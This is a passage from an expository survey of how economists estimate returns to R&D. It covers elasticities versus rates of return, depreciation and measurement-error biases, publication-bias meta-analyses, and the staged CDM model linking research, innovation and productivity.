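Because firms differ in their ratio of output to research capital, economists have to assume either a common elasticity or a common return. Suppose a drug company's research capital is worth half its yearly output and a furniture maker's is worth 2%. With a common elasticity of 0.08, the drug company earns a gross return of 16% on another dollar of research capital and the furniture maker earns 400%. With a common return of 25%, the drug company's elasticity is 0.125 and the furniture maker's is 0.005.

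The 400% return is hard to believe, since a furniture maker that could earn so much would hire more engineers. A common return is the better assumption for firms from very different industries. Hall and colleagues cite Bruno Crépon and Jacques Mairesse, who fitted a more flexible equation and found that elasticities rise with R&D intensity, as a common return would imply. The choice matters less within one industry, where intensities are more alike. A common elasticity may be safer there, because Bronwyn Hall found that estimates of a common return were quite sensitive to minor changes in the sample.

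To convert an elasticity into a return, an economist has to choose a typical ratio of output to research capital. If three firms have ratios of 2, 4 and 30, the mean is 12 and the median is 4. An elasticity of 0.08 then gives a return of 96% using the mean or 32% using the median. Most of the converted returns that Hall and colleagues collected use the mean, which is one reason they are high.

### Research that replaces old research

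Setting δ to zero makes the estimated return too low, because much research spending only replaces obsolete research. Under steady growth, a firm spends (g + δ)K a year but adds only gK to its stock, so the true gross return is larger than the estimate by a factor of (g + δ)/g. With depreciation of 15%, the error is large:

| Yearly growth of research spending | Share of spending that adds to the stock | True return divided by estimate | Estimate if the true gross return is 30% |
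|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17% | 6 | 5% |
| 5% | 25% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2.5 | 12% |

Hall and colleagues give a range of 2.5 to 5 for growth between 3% and 10%, but their own formula gives 6 at 3%.

The error gets worse if the economist then subtracts depreciation to obtain a net return. The pump maker's true net return is 17%, but subtracting 15% depreciation from the estimated 8% would give a net return of −7% a year.

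Correcting the input has sometimes made less difference than the formula predicts. When Hall and Mairesse used research spending net of depreciation for French firms, the estimated return rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The formula assumes that all firms grow at the same steady rate, which real firms don't. Net spending is also a fairly small difference between two large numbers, gross spending and depreciation, and depreciation depends on a guessed rate δ. Errors in measuring net spending may therefore pull the estimate toward zero.

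### Estimates across firms and within them

Hall and colleagues collected elasticities that range from 0.01 to 0.25 and center on about 0.08. They report estimated returns as high as 75% but consider 20 to 30% more likely. Studies that use firms' costs and input prices instead of a production function mostly found returns of 10 to 20%. Elasticities estimated within firms were generally lower than those estimated across firms, and often not statistically different from zero.

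Some of the variation comes from how economists measure labor. The pump maker's research engineers appear in both its workforce and its R&D budget, so they count twice unless the economist removes them from one. French studies found that this double counting lowers the cross-section elasticity substantially. But firms that do more research also employ better-educated workers, and an economist who only counts workers attributes some of their output to research. When economists entered workers with different qualifications separately, the cross-section elasticity for French manufacturers fell by half.

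The within-firm estimates were fragile from the start. Griliches and Mairesse (1998), in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, a chapter first published in 1984, followed 133 large American companies from 1966 to 1977. They estimated the elasticity with and without assuming constant returns to scale in all inputs together, including research capital:

| | Assuming constant returns | Without that assumption |
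|---|---|---|
| Between firms | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Within firms | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The assumption of constant returns to scale fitted comparisons between firms but not changes within firms over time. The within-firm estimates implied that a firm that doubled all its inputs would produce only about 83% more, which is odd because a firm could presumably double its output by building a second factory like its first. Griliches and Mairesse suspected that output and employment were responding to the same shocks.

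They then removed 30 firms with large jumps in their data, generally caused by mergers, and the within-firm elasticity dropped sharply. A company that buys a competitor acquires its sales and its research capital together, so some of the original within-firm evidence came from comparing a small company with a larger one. Dividing the full sample by industry didn't help either. The within-firm elasticity was 0.50 for ten computer companies and −0.32 for fifteen instrument makers. Research capital and physical capital had grown together in these firms, so the regression could hardly separate their effects.

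### How one price index changed the return

Errors in the price index that economists use to deflate sales become errors in measured productivity. If a computer maker sells as many machines as last year at the same price, but each is twice as fast, an ordinary index misses the improvement, as with Griliches's photographic film. Economists build a hedonic index by estimating what buyers pay for speed, memory and other features, so it shows a fall in the price of a given quality of computer, and therefore a rise in output.

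Hall and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Griliches regressed industries' TFP growth from 1973 to 1989 on their R&D intensity and estimated a return of 35.7%. Without the computer industry, the estimate was 13.4%. Computers were the only industry whose output price index allowed for improvements in quality, so their measured productivity grew very fast. Because the industry also did a lot of research, it raised the estimate for the whole sample.

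Griliches then adjusted the output prices of semiconductors and pharmaceuticals for quality. Both industries do a lot of research, and the adjustment raised their measured productivity growth. He also adjusted the computer industry's inputs, because computer makers were using better chips than the statistics showed, so part of their apparent productivity growth belonged to the chip makers. After these changes, the return was 34.8% even with computers excluded.

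The 13.4% was probably too low, because it came from industries whose improvements the statistics had largely missed. But the true return isn't necessarily 35%. Griliches had corrected the prices of only a few industries, and all three figures come from a regression on R&D intensity, which also has the depreciation problem. The safer conclusion is that changing the price indices of a few industries can more than double the estimated return or cut it by more than half.

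The same difficulty may explain why most studies find higher returns to research on production processes than to research on products. A cheaper way to make pumps lowers measured costs, but a better pump raises measured output only if the price index adjusts for quality or customers pay more for it than for rival pumps.

Price indices cause less trouble in comparisons of firms within an industry, because a constant for each industry and year absorbs any error that the firms share. The difference between a firm's own prices and the industry's remains. If a new impeller lets the pump maker charge 10% more than its rivals, its measured output is 10% higher. This is correct for a private return, since the firm earns the money. It is less suitable for measuring technical efficiency, since the firm may also be charging more because it has fewer competitors.

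### Estimates that economists didn't report

An economist who finds that research lowers output may suspect a mistake and try another specification, but may see no reason to do so after finding a return of 30%. Referees and editors may react in the same way. If they do, the average published estimate is too high even when every published regression is sound.

Møen and Thorsen (2012), in *Publication bias in the returns to R&D literature*, looked for signs of publication bias in 94 estimates from 41 studies. They plotted each estimate against its precision. Without such bias, precise estimates should lie close to the true value and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming a symmetric funnel. For rates of return, the side with low and negative estimates was nearly empty.

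They corrected for the gap with a method called trim-and-fill. It removes the extreme high estimates that have no low counterparts, finds the center of the remaining ones, and puts the removed estimates back together with a mirror image of each. If the center is 14%, for instance, an unmatched estimate of 40% gets a hypothetical partner at −12%. The results were:

| | Average before correction | Average after correction | Estimated share of results missing |
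|---|---|---|---|
| Gross rate of return | 18.2% | 13.8% | 26% |
| Elasticity across firms | 0.099 | 0.075 | 20% |
| Elasticity within firms | 0.048 | 0.013 | 33% |

Møen and Thorsen suggest that correcting for publication bias lowers the within-firm estimates most because firm constants magnify the effect of errors in measured research. Such regressions often give estimates near or below zero, which economists then discard as implausible. The correction could also be too large if small studies happen to cover industries with unusually high returns to research, since the funnel plot would then be lopsided even if no results had been withheld.

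A larger meta-analysis gives similar averages. Ugur, Trushin and colleagues (2016), in *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries*, used all 1,253 estimates they found in 65 studies, apart from four outliers, instead of one preferred figure per study. After adjusting for selective reporting, they put the average elasticity for firms at 0.077 and the average gross return at 14%. They found substantial selective reporting of firms' rates of return but no significant selective reporting of elasticities, though their test often fails to detect it. Journal articles reported smaller effects than working papers and other publications, which is evidence against journals mainly accepting large effects.

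Ugur and colleagues also found that elasticities estimated from year-to-year changes were about 0.05 lower than those from pooled comparisons of firms, while those estimated from changes over longer periods were only about 0.02 lower. This fits the view that measurement error hides much of the effect in short-run changes. Even after they accounted for differences in method, country and type of firm, 97% of the remaining variation between firm-level elasticities was not due to sampling error. The average of 0.077 therefore combines estimates of quite different effects.

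A gross return of 14% is below the usual depreciation rate of 15%, so companies would seem to be losing money on research. Ugur and colleagues take this as a sign of serious downward bias, and Møen and Thorsen think publication bias may have hidden the need to revise the research-capital model. Much of the puzzle may come from ignoring depreciation in the intensity regression. Hall and Mairesse's estimates rose by 5 to 7 points when they used net spending. Adding that to the 14% gives a gross return of about 20% and a net return of about 5%. Applying the full formula at 10% research growth gives a gross return of 35% and a net return of 20%. The consultancy Frontier Economics also found an average of 14% after correcting for selection, but thinks the true return is probably higher because many studies miss effects that take more than a year to appear.

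### Whether research has become less productive

Two recent studies of American manufacturing found opposite trends in how strongly productivity responds to research. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, matched the Census Bureau's R&D surveys to over 670,000 yearly observations of factories and other establishments. They estimated that the elasticity of TFP with respect to the previous year's research spending rose from 0.010 in 1977–1991 to 0.019 in 2008–2018. Doubling research spending was therefore associated with about 0.7% higher TFP in the early period and 1.3% in the later one. When they included a separate constant for each establishment, the elasticity rose from close to zero to 0.010.

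These elasticities are well below the usual 0.08, partly because the sample includes many small firms, which have lower estimates, and because the study subtracts materials as well as labor and capital. The increase is more informative than the level. The surveys added many small firms over the years, but Ando and colleagues reweighted the data to keep the mix of firms similar, and found a rise among publicly traded companies too.

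They also estimate that the gross return rose from 8.8% to 23.5% if depreciation was 15% throughout. They infer that research must now become obsolete faster, because companies should invest until the return equals the cost of holding research capital, and neither interest rates nor the after-tax price of research had risen. But their figures fit this explanation poorly. Depreciation of 30% in the later period would make the research stock smaller and raise the estimated gross return to 48.3%. That leaves 18% after depreciation, compared with 8.5% if depreciation was 15%, so assuming faster obsolescence makes the unexplained rise in returns larger. The rising elasticity is better evidence, because it hardly depends on the depreciation rate.

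In *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) conclude instead that research has become less productive. TFP growth in manufacturing fell from about 1.3% a year in 1987–2007 to near zero in 2010–2022, although research spending rose relative to firms' size. Using data on industries and listed companies, they find that the elasticity of productivity with respect to R&D was larger in 1987–2006 than in 1987–2022 as a whole. Since the longer period includes the earlier one, the elasticity after 2006 was probably lower still.

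Both results could be right if research increasingly helps firms take sales from one another. A company that outspends its rivals would then gain more than it used to, so the elasticity that Ando and colleagues estimate would rise, while the industry gained little overall. Their regressions also include a constant for each year, which absorbs any slowdown that all firms share. The firm-level evidence alone therefore can't show whether useful ideas have become harder to find.

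### Why the return is not a constant

Estimates of the return vary, which supports the warning by Hall and colleagues that it is not a "scientific constant". Competition for funds should make the returns that companies expect roughly equal across industries, but actual returns also depend on luck. One study in their survey found returns for large firms ranging from 25% in chemicals to 160% in transportation equipment.

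Lehr (2025), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, found large differences in returns to R&D across listed American firms. These differences persist over time, whereas differences due to luck alone would fade as good and bad years averaged out. Lehr attributes them to barriers that keep research money from moving to the firms where it would earn the most, though lasting differences in risk or depreciation could look similar in the data. At the level of whole economies, Ziesemer (2025), in *Endogenous R&D elasticities of productivity functions and BERD bias*, let the elasticities vary and found that they change with growth in human capital and output per worker, among other conditions. Applying an average elasticity to a much larger research budget therefore means assuming that these conditions will stay roughly as they were in the sample.

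## Finding and correcting bias in the regressions

A firm can plan its research budget around an elasticity of 0.08 only if that number reflects the effect of research on output. Several problems can bias the regressions, some making the estimate too high and others making it too low.

The best-known problem is simultaneity, in which research spending responds to the same shocks that move output. A pump maker with a full order book has the money to hire engineers and expects to sell whatever they design. Its research spending and output rise together before the new engineers have designed anything, so the regression overestimates the effect of research.

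### Why firms choose different amounts of research

Griliches saw a more basic problem behind this one. If all firms had the same production function and paid the same prices, they would all choose the same amount of research, and an economist would have only one data point, which is not enough to fit a line. If firms choose different amounts, the economist has to know why in order to estimate how research affects output.

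A small model shows how much depends on the reason. Suppose a firm's output Y is A × K^γ, where A is its productivity and K its research capital, and ignore labor and machines. Each unit of K costs c a year. The firm adds research until one more unit earns exactly what it costs:

γ × Y/K = c, so Y = (c/γ) × K

If firms differ only in productivity, c/γ is the same for all of them, so output is proportional to research capital. A logarithmic regression then gives an elasticity of 1, whatever the value of γ. If firms differ only in their research costs, they all lie on the curve Y = A × K^γ, and the regression gives the true γ, say 0.08.

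Real estimates are far from 1, partly because research capital adjusts slowly. But the model explains why economists want differences in the cost of research that are unrelated to productivity. Griliches doubted that price data would supply them, because nobody published a price index for research in detailed industries, and such an index would mostly follow wages and the cost of capital anyway. He saw one possible exception in tax rules that make research cheaper for some firms than for others.

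Some estimates show signs of simultaneity. Hall and colleagues report that some studies find higher elasticities when they measure research capital at the end of the year instead of the beginning, probably because good sales raise the same year's research budget. Another sign is an implausible estimate of returns to scale. Cuneo and Mairesse (1984), in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level in French Manufacturing*, followed 182 French companies from 1972 to 1977. Their within-firm estimates imply that a company that doubled all its inputs would produce only about 71% more.

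Cuneo and Mairesse tried leaving labor out of the regression because hiring responds to shocks faster than either kind of capital does. If firms hire until an extra worker adds only enough output to cover the wage, the coefficient on research capital becomes γ/(1 − β), where β is the elasticity of output with respect to labor. With β at 0.6, their results for firms in chemicals, drugs and electronics imply a γ of about 0.13 across firms and 0.04 within them, compared with 0.21 and 0.14 when they included labor. The lower figures are not necessarily better, because the method assumes that markets are competitive and that wage differences are unrelated to research capital. Cuneo and Mairesse didn't consider it a major improvement.

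### Fixed effects and lagged values

If A is permanent, a fixed effect removes it. Griliches applied this and other corrections to American companies that did research, using data from 1973, 1978, 1983 and 1988:

| Sample and method | Observations | R&D elasticity (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 214 firms with complete records, pooled | 856 | 0.034 (0.015) |
| The same firms, with fixed effects | 856 | 0.099 (0.027) |
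| All firms, pooled | 2,971 | 0.038 (0.007) |
| All firms with the necessary earlier data, productivity inferred from investment | 1,571 | 0.081 (0.016) |
| The same, also correcting for exit | 1,571 | 0.077 (0.019) |

Adding fixed effects nearly tripled the estimated elasticity for research, to 0.099, though it should have lowered the estimate if more productive firms did more research. The elasticity for physical capital fell from 0.46 to 0.18, so the pooled regression may have attributed some of the effect of research to physical capital. Temporary shocks could still bias the fixed-effects estimate.

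Economists can remove part of a temporary shock if they assume that it fades at a steady rate. Suppose 70% of last year's shock carries over to this year. Subtracting 70% of last year's equation from this year's leaves only the new part of the shock, which the firm couldn't have foreseen. The new part should be unrelated to what the firm did in earlier years, so past changes in inputs and output can serve as instruments. When Griliches used this method on 676 manufacturers from 1982 to 1987, his preferred estimate was 0.03.

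Lagged values are hard to interpret as instruments. A firm's inputs depend on their own past values because firms adjust slowly and make mistakes, but the economist doesn't observe the changes in demand or technology that set off the adjustment. Griliches therefore doubted whether lagged values amount to an informative experiment. Lagged values can also be weak instruments. Hall and colleagues note that estimates from differences alone are often very imprecise, and that adding the equation in levels makes them more precise but often brings them close to the ordinary regression estimates whose bias the instruments were meant to correct.

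Griliches concluded that research has a significant effect, with an elasticity between about 0.03 and 0.08. For a firm whose research capital is worth a quarter of its output, that is a gross return of 12% to 32%.

### Inferring productivity from investment

The 0.081 in the table comes from a method that Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes developed in a 1996 study of telecommunications equipment makers. They reasoned that managers know how productive their firm is, and that their investment reveals it. If two pump makers have the same machines and one invests twice as much, it is presumably the more productive one. The estimation has three steps:

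1. Regress output on labor and a flexible function of investment and the capital stocks. The function stands in for productivity, so the coefficient on labor should no longer pick it up.
2. Subtract labor's contribution from output. For any trial values of the capital elasticities, the remainder gives each firm's productivity, which the economist divides into a part predictable from last year and a surprise.
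3. Choose the elasticities at which the surprises are unrelated to the capital stocks, since the firm built those stocks before the surprise.

Unlike a fixed effect, this method lets productivity change over time and doesn't discard the differences between firms. But Griliches thought it rested on two very strong assumptions. Productivity must be the only thing about the firm that the economist can't see, and nothing else unobserved may affect investment. In practice, firms also invest because they expect lower interest rates, get a tax break or foresee more demand. In Griliches's data, the correction again raised the estimate for research, although correcting for simultaneity should have lowered it. He concluded that either simultaneity mattered little in these data or the method hadn't fully removed it.

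James Levinsohn and Amil Petrin later inferred productivity from purchases of materials, which firms can adjust at once. Daniel Ackerberg, Kevin Caves and Garth Frazer then showed that the first step of both versions can't estimate labor's coefficient if a firm's hiring also depends only on its capital and productivity, because labor doesn't vary once that step holds those two fixed. They estimated the coefficient in a later step instead.

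### Letting research change productivity

All three methods assume that productivity evolves by itself, which is an odd assumption for studying research. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2013), in *R&D and Productivity: Estimating Endogenous Productivity*, replaced it with this equation:

productivity next year = g(productivity this year, R&D this year) + surprise

The economist estimates the function g from the data, and it can take almost any shape. This year's productivity already reflects earlier research, so the economist needs neither a research stock nor a depreciation rate. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu worked out each firm's productivity from its hours of labor, using the formula for how much labor a profit-maximizing firm would hire at its wages and prices. Their data covered 1,870 Spanish manufacturers in nine industries during the 1990s and included each firm's wages and prices.

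Depending on the industry, surprises accounted for between 25% and 75% of the variance in productivity. Two pump makers could therefore spend the same amount on research every year and end up with very different productivity. The surprises include everything unforeseen, such as a change of managers, so they overstate the luck in research itself. The effect of research also depended on how productive the firm already was, and the two often reinforced each other. On average, research had a larger elasticity than in models with a research stock, and productivity faded faster. The return on research was often twice the return on physical capital.

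The method requires firms to decide on research before they learn of the surprise. If engineers know in December that a prototype works, and the firm raises its research budget in response, the budget and next year's productivity rise for the same reason and the estimate is too high. The method also requires that firms can adjust labor freely. This is more believable in Spain than in many countries because 14% to 33% of workers were temporary, depending on the industry.

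Doraszelski and Jaumandreu tested whether the labor formula and the production function implied the same elasticities, as they should, and rejected this in two of the nine industries. When they inferred productivity from materials instead, they rejected it in four. They suspect measurement error, since over 40% of the firms bought parts from contractors and their "materials" therefore included some things that other firms made themselves.

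### Errors in measured research

A firm may record a December bill in January, or count routine testing as research in one year and not in the next. Such errors pull the coefficient toward zero. If measured research is true research plus a random error, then:

estimated elasticity = true elasticity × variance of true research / (variance of true research + variance of errors)

Errors in measured research spending spread firms out along the horizontal axis without changing their output, which flattens the fitted line. This effect, called attenuation, does little harm in comparisons between firms, because their research budgets differ enormously. But Griliches and Hausman's *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* presents it as a leading explanation for the low coefficients that economists find within the same firm over time.

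Suppose the logarithm of true research capital has a variance of 1 across firms and a correlation of 0.98 from one year to the next, and the errors have a variance of 0.02 and are independent each year. Subtracting last year's figure removes nearly all the true variation but doubles the variance of the errors, because both years contain one:

| Comparison | Variance of true research | Variance of errors | Estimate if the true elasticity is 0.08 |
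|---|---|---|---|
| Between firms | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.078 |
| Changes over one year | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Changes over five years | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.066 |

An estimate that grows as the economist compares years further apart is therefore a sign of measurement error. Griliches and Hausman showed that economists can often use panel data to recover the true coefficient without an outside instrument. In the example, the errors add the same 0.04 to the variance of one-year and five-year changes, so subtracting one variance from the other removes it. The covariance of research and output, which random errors don't affect, is 0.0032 over one year and 0.0154 over five. Dividing the difference in covariances by the difference in measured variances gives (0.0154 − 0.0032)/(0.232 − 0.080), or 0.08.

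The correction fails if the errors persist, as when a firm misclassifies the same laboratory every year. It also assumes that nothing else makes the five-year estimate larger, but two other things can. Research takes time to pay off, and five years of good sales give a firm time to expand its laboratory.

The usual remedies for simultaneity make attenuation worse. Griliches and Mairesse write in *Production Functions* that economists trying to escape simultaneity have moved to "thinner and thinner slices of data".

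### Running the regression backwards

When an economist can't correct the errors, the reverse regression of research on patents may still bracket the true value, as it did in the comparison of large and small firms. Multiplying the ordinary slope by the reverse one gives the share of variance explained, R², and therefore:

upper bound = lower bound / R²

The bracket is narrow when the points lie close to a line, as they do across large firms. Griliches found a wide bracket within firms, from 0.3–0.6 up to 5–10, because the reverse slope there is only 0.1 to 0.2. These figures imply that changes in research account for only about 3% to 12% of the variance in changes in patents.

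It is implausible that 1% more research brings 10% more patents. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.9, but half of the variance in R&D changes comes from development costs unrelated to patents. The ordinary regression then gives 0.45, the lower bound. If luck in patenting has five times the variance of total R&D changes, regressing R&D on patents gives a slope of about 0.08, and the reciprocal of that slope is the upper bound, about 12. The true elasticity is close to the lower bound because patents are much noisier than research.

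Griliches stresses that the company in such an example has made no accounting mistake, because development costs are part of R&D. Even the lower bound may not hold if a promising discovery leads a firm to both patent and spend more, because this simultaneity can push the ordinary regression slope above the true elasticity.

### Firms that disappear, merge or report no research

Economists often keep only the firms with complete records, which excludes those that fail. Griliches and Haim Regev found that Israeli companies had unusually low productivity in the years before they closed, a pattern they called "the shadow of death". Excluding failed firms biases the estimated capital elasticities downward if large firms can survive bad luck that would close small ones.

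For example, small pump makers produce an average of 100 units, and large ones with ten times the research capital produce 120, which implies an elasticity of 0.08. Luck raises or lowers each firm's output by 10%. If the unlucky small firms close, the remaining small firms produce 110, while the large firms still produce 108 or 132. The estimated elasticity then falls to 0.036.

Olley and Pakes correct for this by estimating each firm's chance of survival and adding it to the third step of their method. In Griliches's data the correction only changed the estimate from 0.081 to 0.077. One reason is that research firms often leave the data because another company buys them, which Griliches counts as a success. If buyers choose the most productive small firms, the bias runs in the opposite direction, and the economist needs to know why each firm left. (Stock-market listing causes a related problem,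 since only the more promising small firms enter such data at all.)

Mergers also distort the records of the firms that remain. Cuneo and Mairesse dropped about 25 French firms whose plant, sales or workforce had more than doubled or fallen by more than half. This removes most mergers, but it may also remove a company that doubled its sales because its research succeeded. If the data cover a longer period, an economist can keep a merged company and treat it as two firms, one before the merger and one after. The treatment of outliers can change the estimated return on research considerably. Hall and colleagues cite a study in which discarding influential outliers lowered the return by 3.8%, while giving all outliers less weight lowered it by 29.5%.

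Studies usually leave out firms that report no research, which creates a further gap. In every industry that Doraszelski and Jaumandreu studied, more than four in ten observations had no R&D. They kept these firms by estimating one function g for years with research and another for years without, which let them compare firms that do research with firms that don't. But firms that do only informal research still count as doing none, which makes the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

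### Research staff counted twice

Suppose two pump makers each have 900 production workers, and one also employs 100 researchers whose work raises output by 8%. Company accounts show 1,000 employees at one firm and 900 at the other. With a labor elasticity of 0.6, an economist would expect the extra employees to raise output by about 6.5%, and would attribute only the remaining 1.5% or so to research. Counting laboratory equipment as physical capital causes the same problem.

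Output also needs a correction. Value added is sales minus purchased inputs, and French accounts deducted research materials as if the firm had used them up in production. This practice, called expensing, makes research-intensive firms look less productive.

Cuneo and Mairesse had the data to correct all three. In chemicals, drugs and electronics, the uncorrected figures were about 3% too low for value added, 5% too high for physical capital and 10% too high for labor. These modest corrections had large effects on the R&D elasticity:

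| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Research-intensive firms, pooled | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Research-intensive firms, within firms | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Other firms, pooled | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Other firms, within firms | 0.06 | 0.08 |

About half of the pooled bias in the research-intensive industries came from labor. The correction also removed most of the gap between the pooled and within-firm estimates in those industries, so an accounting error can explain part of the apparent difference between methods. But to make the correction, an economist needs to know how many people each firm employs in research and how it divides its research budget, which company accounts seldom show.

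Economists who lacked these data usually interpreted their estimates as an excess return, meaning the return on research above what its staff and equipment normally earn. Schankerman (1981), in *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to r&d*, accepted this interpretation for calculations of TFP growth. He found that the bias made measured TFP growth in postwar American manufacturing up to 30% too low. He warned that the bias can differ between samples and periods, so no standard adjustment will correct it.

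In regressions, the French data support the excess-return interpretation only across firms. In that comparison, the true elasticity should roughly equal the uncorrected elasticity plus the physical capital elasticity times the ratio of research capital to physical capital. For the research-intensive firms, this gives 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is close to the corrected estimate. Within firms, the formula overcorrects because a company's share of researchers changes little from year to year.

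### Sales are not quantities

When economists measure output as sales divided by an industry-wide price index, they understate the rise in output at a firm that has to cut its own price to sell more. Tor Jakob Klette and Griliches worked out the consequences in 1996. If a firm's sales volume rises by e percent when it lowers its price by 1%, each 1% of extra output lowers the price by 1/e percent and raises revenue by only 1 − 1/e percent. Every elasticity in the regression is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/e.

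With e at 6, a firm with constant returns to scale would appear to have returns of 0.83, so doubling all inputs would raise measured output by about 78%. Unmeasured prices could therefore explain some of the puzzling decreasing returns that economists find within firms and usually attribute to simultaneity. Unmeasured prices can't easily explain why the same data show constant returns across firms, unless large firms sell more products or reach more markets instead of cutting prices.

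Research has a second effect, because it can make customers want the product more. If φ is the percentage by which 1% more research capital raises demand at a given price, the coefficient on research in a revenue regression is:

γ × (1 − 1/e) + φ/e

Very different kinds of research can produce the same coefficient. With e at 5, for example:

| What research does | γ, effect on efficiency | φ, effect on demand | Estimated coefficient |
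|---|---|---|---|
| Only lowers production costs | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Some of each | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Only makes pumps more attractive | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The estimate overstates the effect on efficiency whenever the effect on demand is larger than the effect on efficiency. (Griliches writes that the estimate is too low in that case, but his formula implies that it is too high.) Klette and Griliches used total industry sales to estimate e, which corrects the estimate of returns to scale but can't separate γ from φ. Prices for each firm, like those in the Spanish data, help more. But if a better pump sells at a higher price, dividing sales by that price removes the improvement along with the price increase, unless the price index adjusts for quality.

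*On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (Van Dijcke, 2024) proves that better statistical methods can't substitute for the missing prices. It considers firms that minimize costs and charge different prices, and an economist who observes their revenue, inputs and input prices. Even under the usual assumptions about how productivity evolves, the economist can't recover either the production function or the firms' productivity from these data. If a firm becomes 1% more productive, it makes 1% more pumps from the same inputs, but its cost per additional pump falls by 1%. Price equals this cost times a markup, and once the economist expresses the markup in terms of the firm's spending on inputs, the two changes cancel.

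In the Cobb–Douglas case, economists can use revenue data to estimate the ratio of the labor elasticity to the materials elasticity, but not the elasticity of any input that is slow to adjust, such as machines or research capital. Industry price indices help only if all firms charge the same price, and neither input prices nor revenue growth adds the missing information. Only correct assumptions about customers' demand can supply it. Without prices, economists can still estimate how much revenue research brings in, but only if research spending varies for reasons unrelated to the firm's other prospects.

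## Models that link spending, innovation and productivity in stages

Economists at first fitted patent equations and productivity equations separately. Crépon, Duguet and Mairesse (1998), in *Research, Innovation, and Productivity*, joined them into one model in which research leads to innovation, which raises productivity. Economists call it the CDM model, after its authors' initials, and use it mainly with innovation surveys, in which companies report whether they have introduced new products or processes. Mairesse, Mohnen and Notten (2025), in *Innovation and Productivity*, reviewed firm-level studies from 2013 to 2023 and found that about three-quarters used or extended the CDM model.

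### The four equations

In simplified form, the model is:

firm does research if: a × characteristics + e₁ > 0

log R = b × characteristics + e₂

log N = α × log R + c × characteristics + e₃

log output per worker = π × log N + β × log capital per worker + other controls + e₄

R is research per employee and N is innovation per employee, measured by patents or by sales of new products. The characteristics include the firm's size, industry and market share. When N is a number of patents, the third equation becomes a count model.

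Economists estimate the first two equations together because firms that report research are not a random sample. A small pump maker that does research when few similar firms do probably has an unusual reason, such as a gifted engineer, which may also lead it to spend more than expected. A selection model estimates how closely the error terms e₁ and e₂ are related and uses the result to correct the spending equation. The corrected equation can predict research for every firm, including those whose informal research never appears in their accounts.

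The innovation equation uses this prediction instead of reported research, and the productivity equation likewise uses predicted innovation. This is meant to avoid simultaneity by leaving out e₂, which includes temporary shocks such as a boom in orders. The prediction also leaves out random reporting errors, which cause attenuation. This works only if the characteristics used for the prediction are unrelated to those shocks and errors.

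Crépon and colleagues estimated the equations as a system. This uses the data more efficiently than estimating one stage at a time, but a mistake in one equation can distort the others. Many later researchers estimate the stages separately, which is simpler, but the usual standard errors then don't account for the uncertainty in the predictions carried from one stage to the next. Economists often correct this with the bootstrap, redrawing the sample of firms many times and repeating every stage on each new sample.

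### One firm through the chain

A pump maker reports $10,000 of research per employee in a busy year, but the second equation predicts $8,000 for a firm with its characteristics. If α is 0.5 and π is 0.1, a 10% increase in predicted research has these effects:

| Per employee | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $8,000 | $8,800 |
| Sales of new products | $40,000 | $41,950 |
| Output | $200,000 | $200,960 |

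New-product sales rise by 4.9% and output by about 0.5%. Multiplying the two elasticities gives the same result, since 0.5 × 0.1 is 0.05. The firm spends $800 more per employee each year and eventually produces about $960 more, but the equations contain no delays or depreciation, so they don't give a rate of return.

Substituting the innovation equation into the productivity equation eliminates N and leaves research with a coefficient of απ. Mairesse, Mohnen and Kremp (2005), in *The Importance of R&D and Innovation for Productivity*, treat the production function with research capital as a reduced form of CDM, meaning the equation that remains after removing the intermediate step. If all the assumptions hold, the single equation and the staged model should both give a research coefficient of 0.05.

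### From France to innovation surveys elsewhere

Crépon and colleagues used data on French manufacturers that included European patents and the share of sales from new products. Firms were more likely to do research if they were larger, were more diversified or had a higher market share. Among firms that did research, research capital was proportional to size. Firms that did more research had more patents and a larger share of sales from new products, and more innovative firms were more productive, even after controls for workers' skills and physical capital. Correcting for both selection and simultaneity changed the estimates noticeably, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that economists have to correct for the two together.

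In 2006 Rachel Griffith and three coauthors used a version of the model to compare France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They found that research, innovation and productivity were related in broadly similar ways in all four, but that the countries differed more in how much productivity varied with innovation.

Mairesse and colleagues find a generally positive relationship between innovation and productivity in rich and developing countries, and in small and large firms. The productivity gap between innovators and other firms varies a good deal. In *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants*, Masso and Tiwari (2022) estimate that in Estonia it is 21% to 30% for new firms and 10% to 13% for established ones. Firms in their data reported a new product or process in 74% of the yearly observations but R&D in about 30%, so much of the innovation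 happened without formal research.

### What counts as an innovation

Part of that difference comes from the survey questions. Most innovation surveys follow the Oslo Manual, a set of international guidelines that counts a product or process as an innovation even if it is new only to the firm. A pump maker that buys a computer-controlled lathe its rivals have used for years can report a process innovation. The questions usually cover three years and often ask only for a yes or no, so a firm that bought one lathe can give the same answer as a firm that rebuilt its factory.

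Process innovations are harder to measure than product innovations. A company can estimate the share of its revenue that comes from new pumps, but a new way of casting them has no sales of its own. Mairesse and Stéphane Robin compared several specifications on French data and found errors in both reported research and reported innovation, with larger errors in innovation. Using predicted values helps if these errors are random, but not if, for example, large firms are better at remembering what they changed.

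Many studies nevertheless find that productivity depends more on process innovation than on product innovation. In South Korean manufacturing, and in a sample from seven European countries, product innovation was even associated with lower productivity. Mairesse and colleagues suggest that a new product may simply replace an old one, or that workers may need time to learn to make it efficiently.

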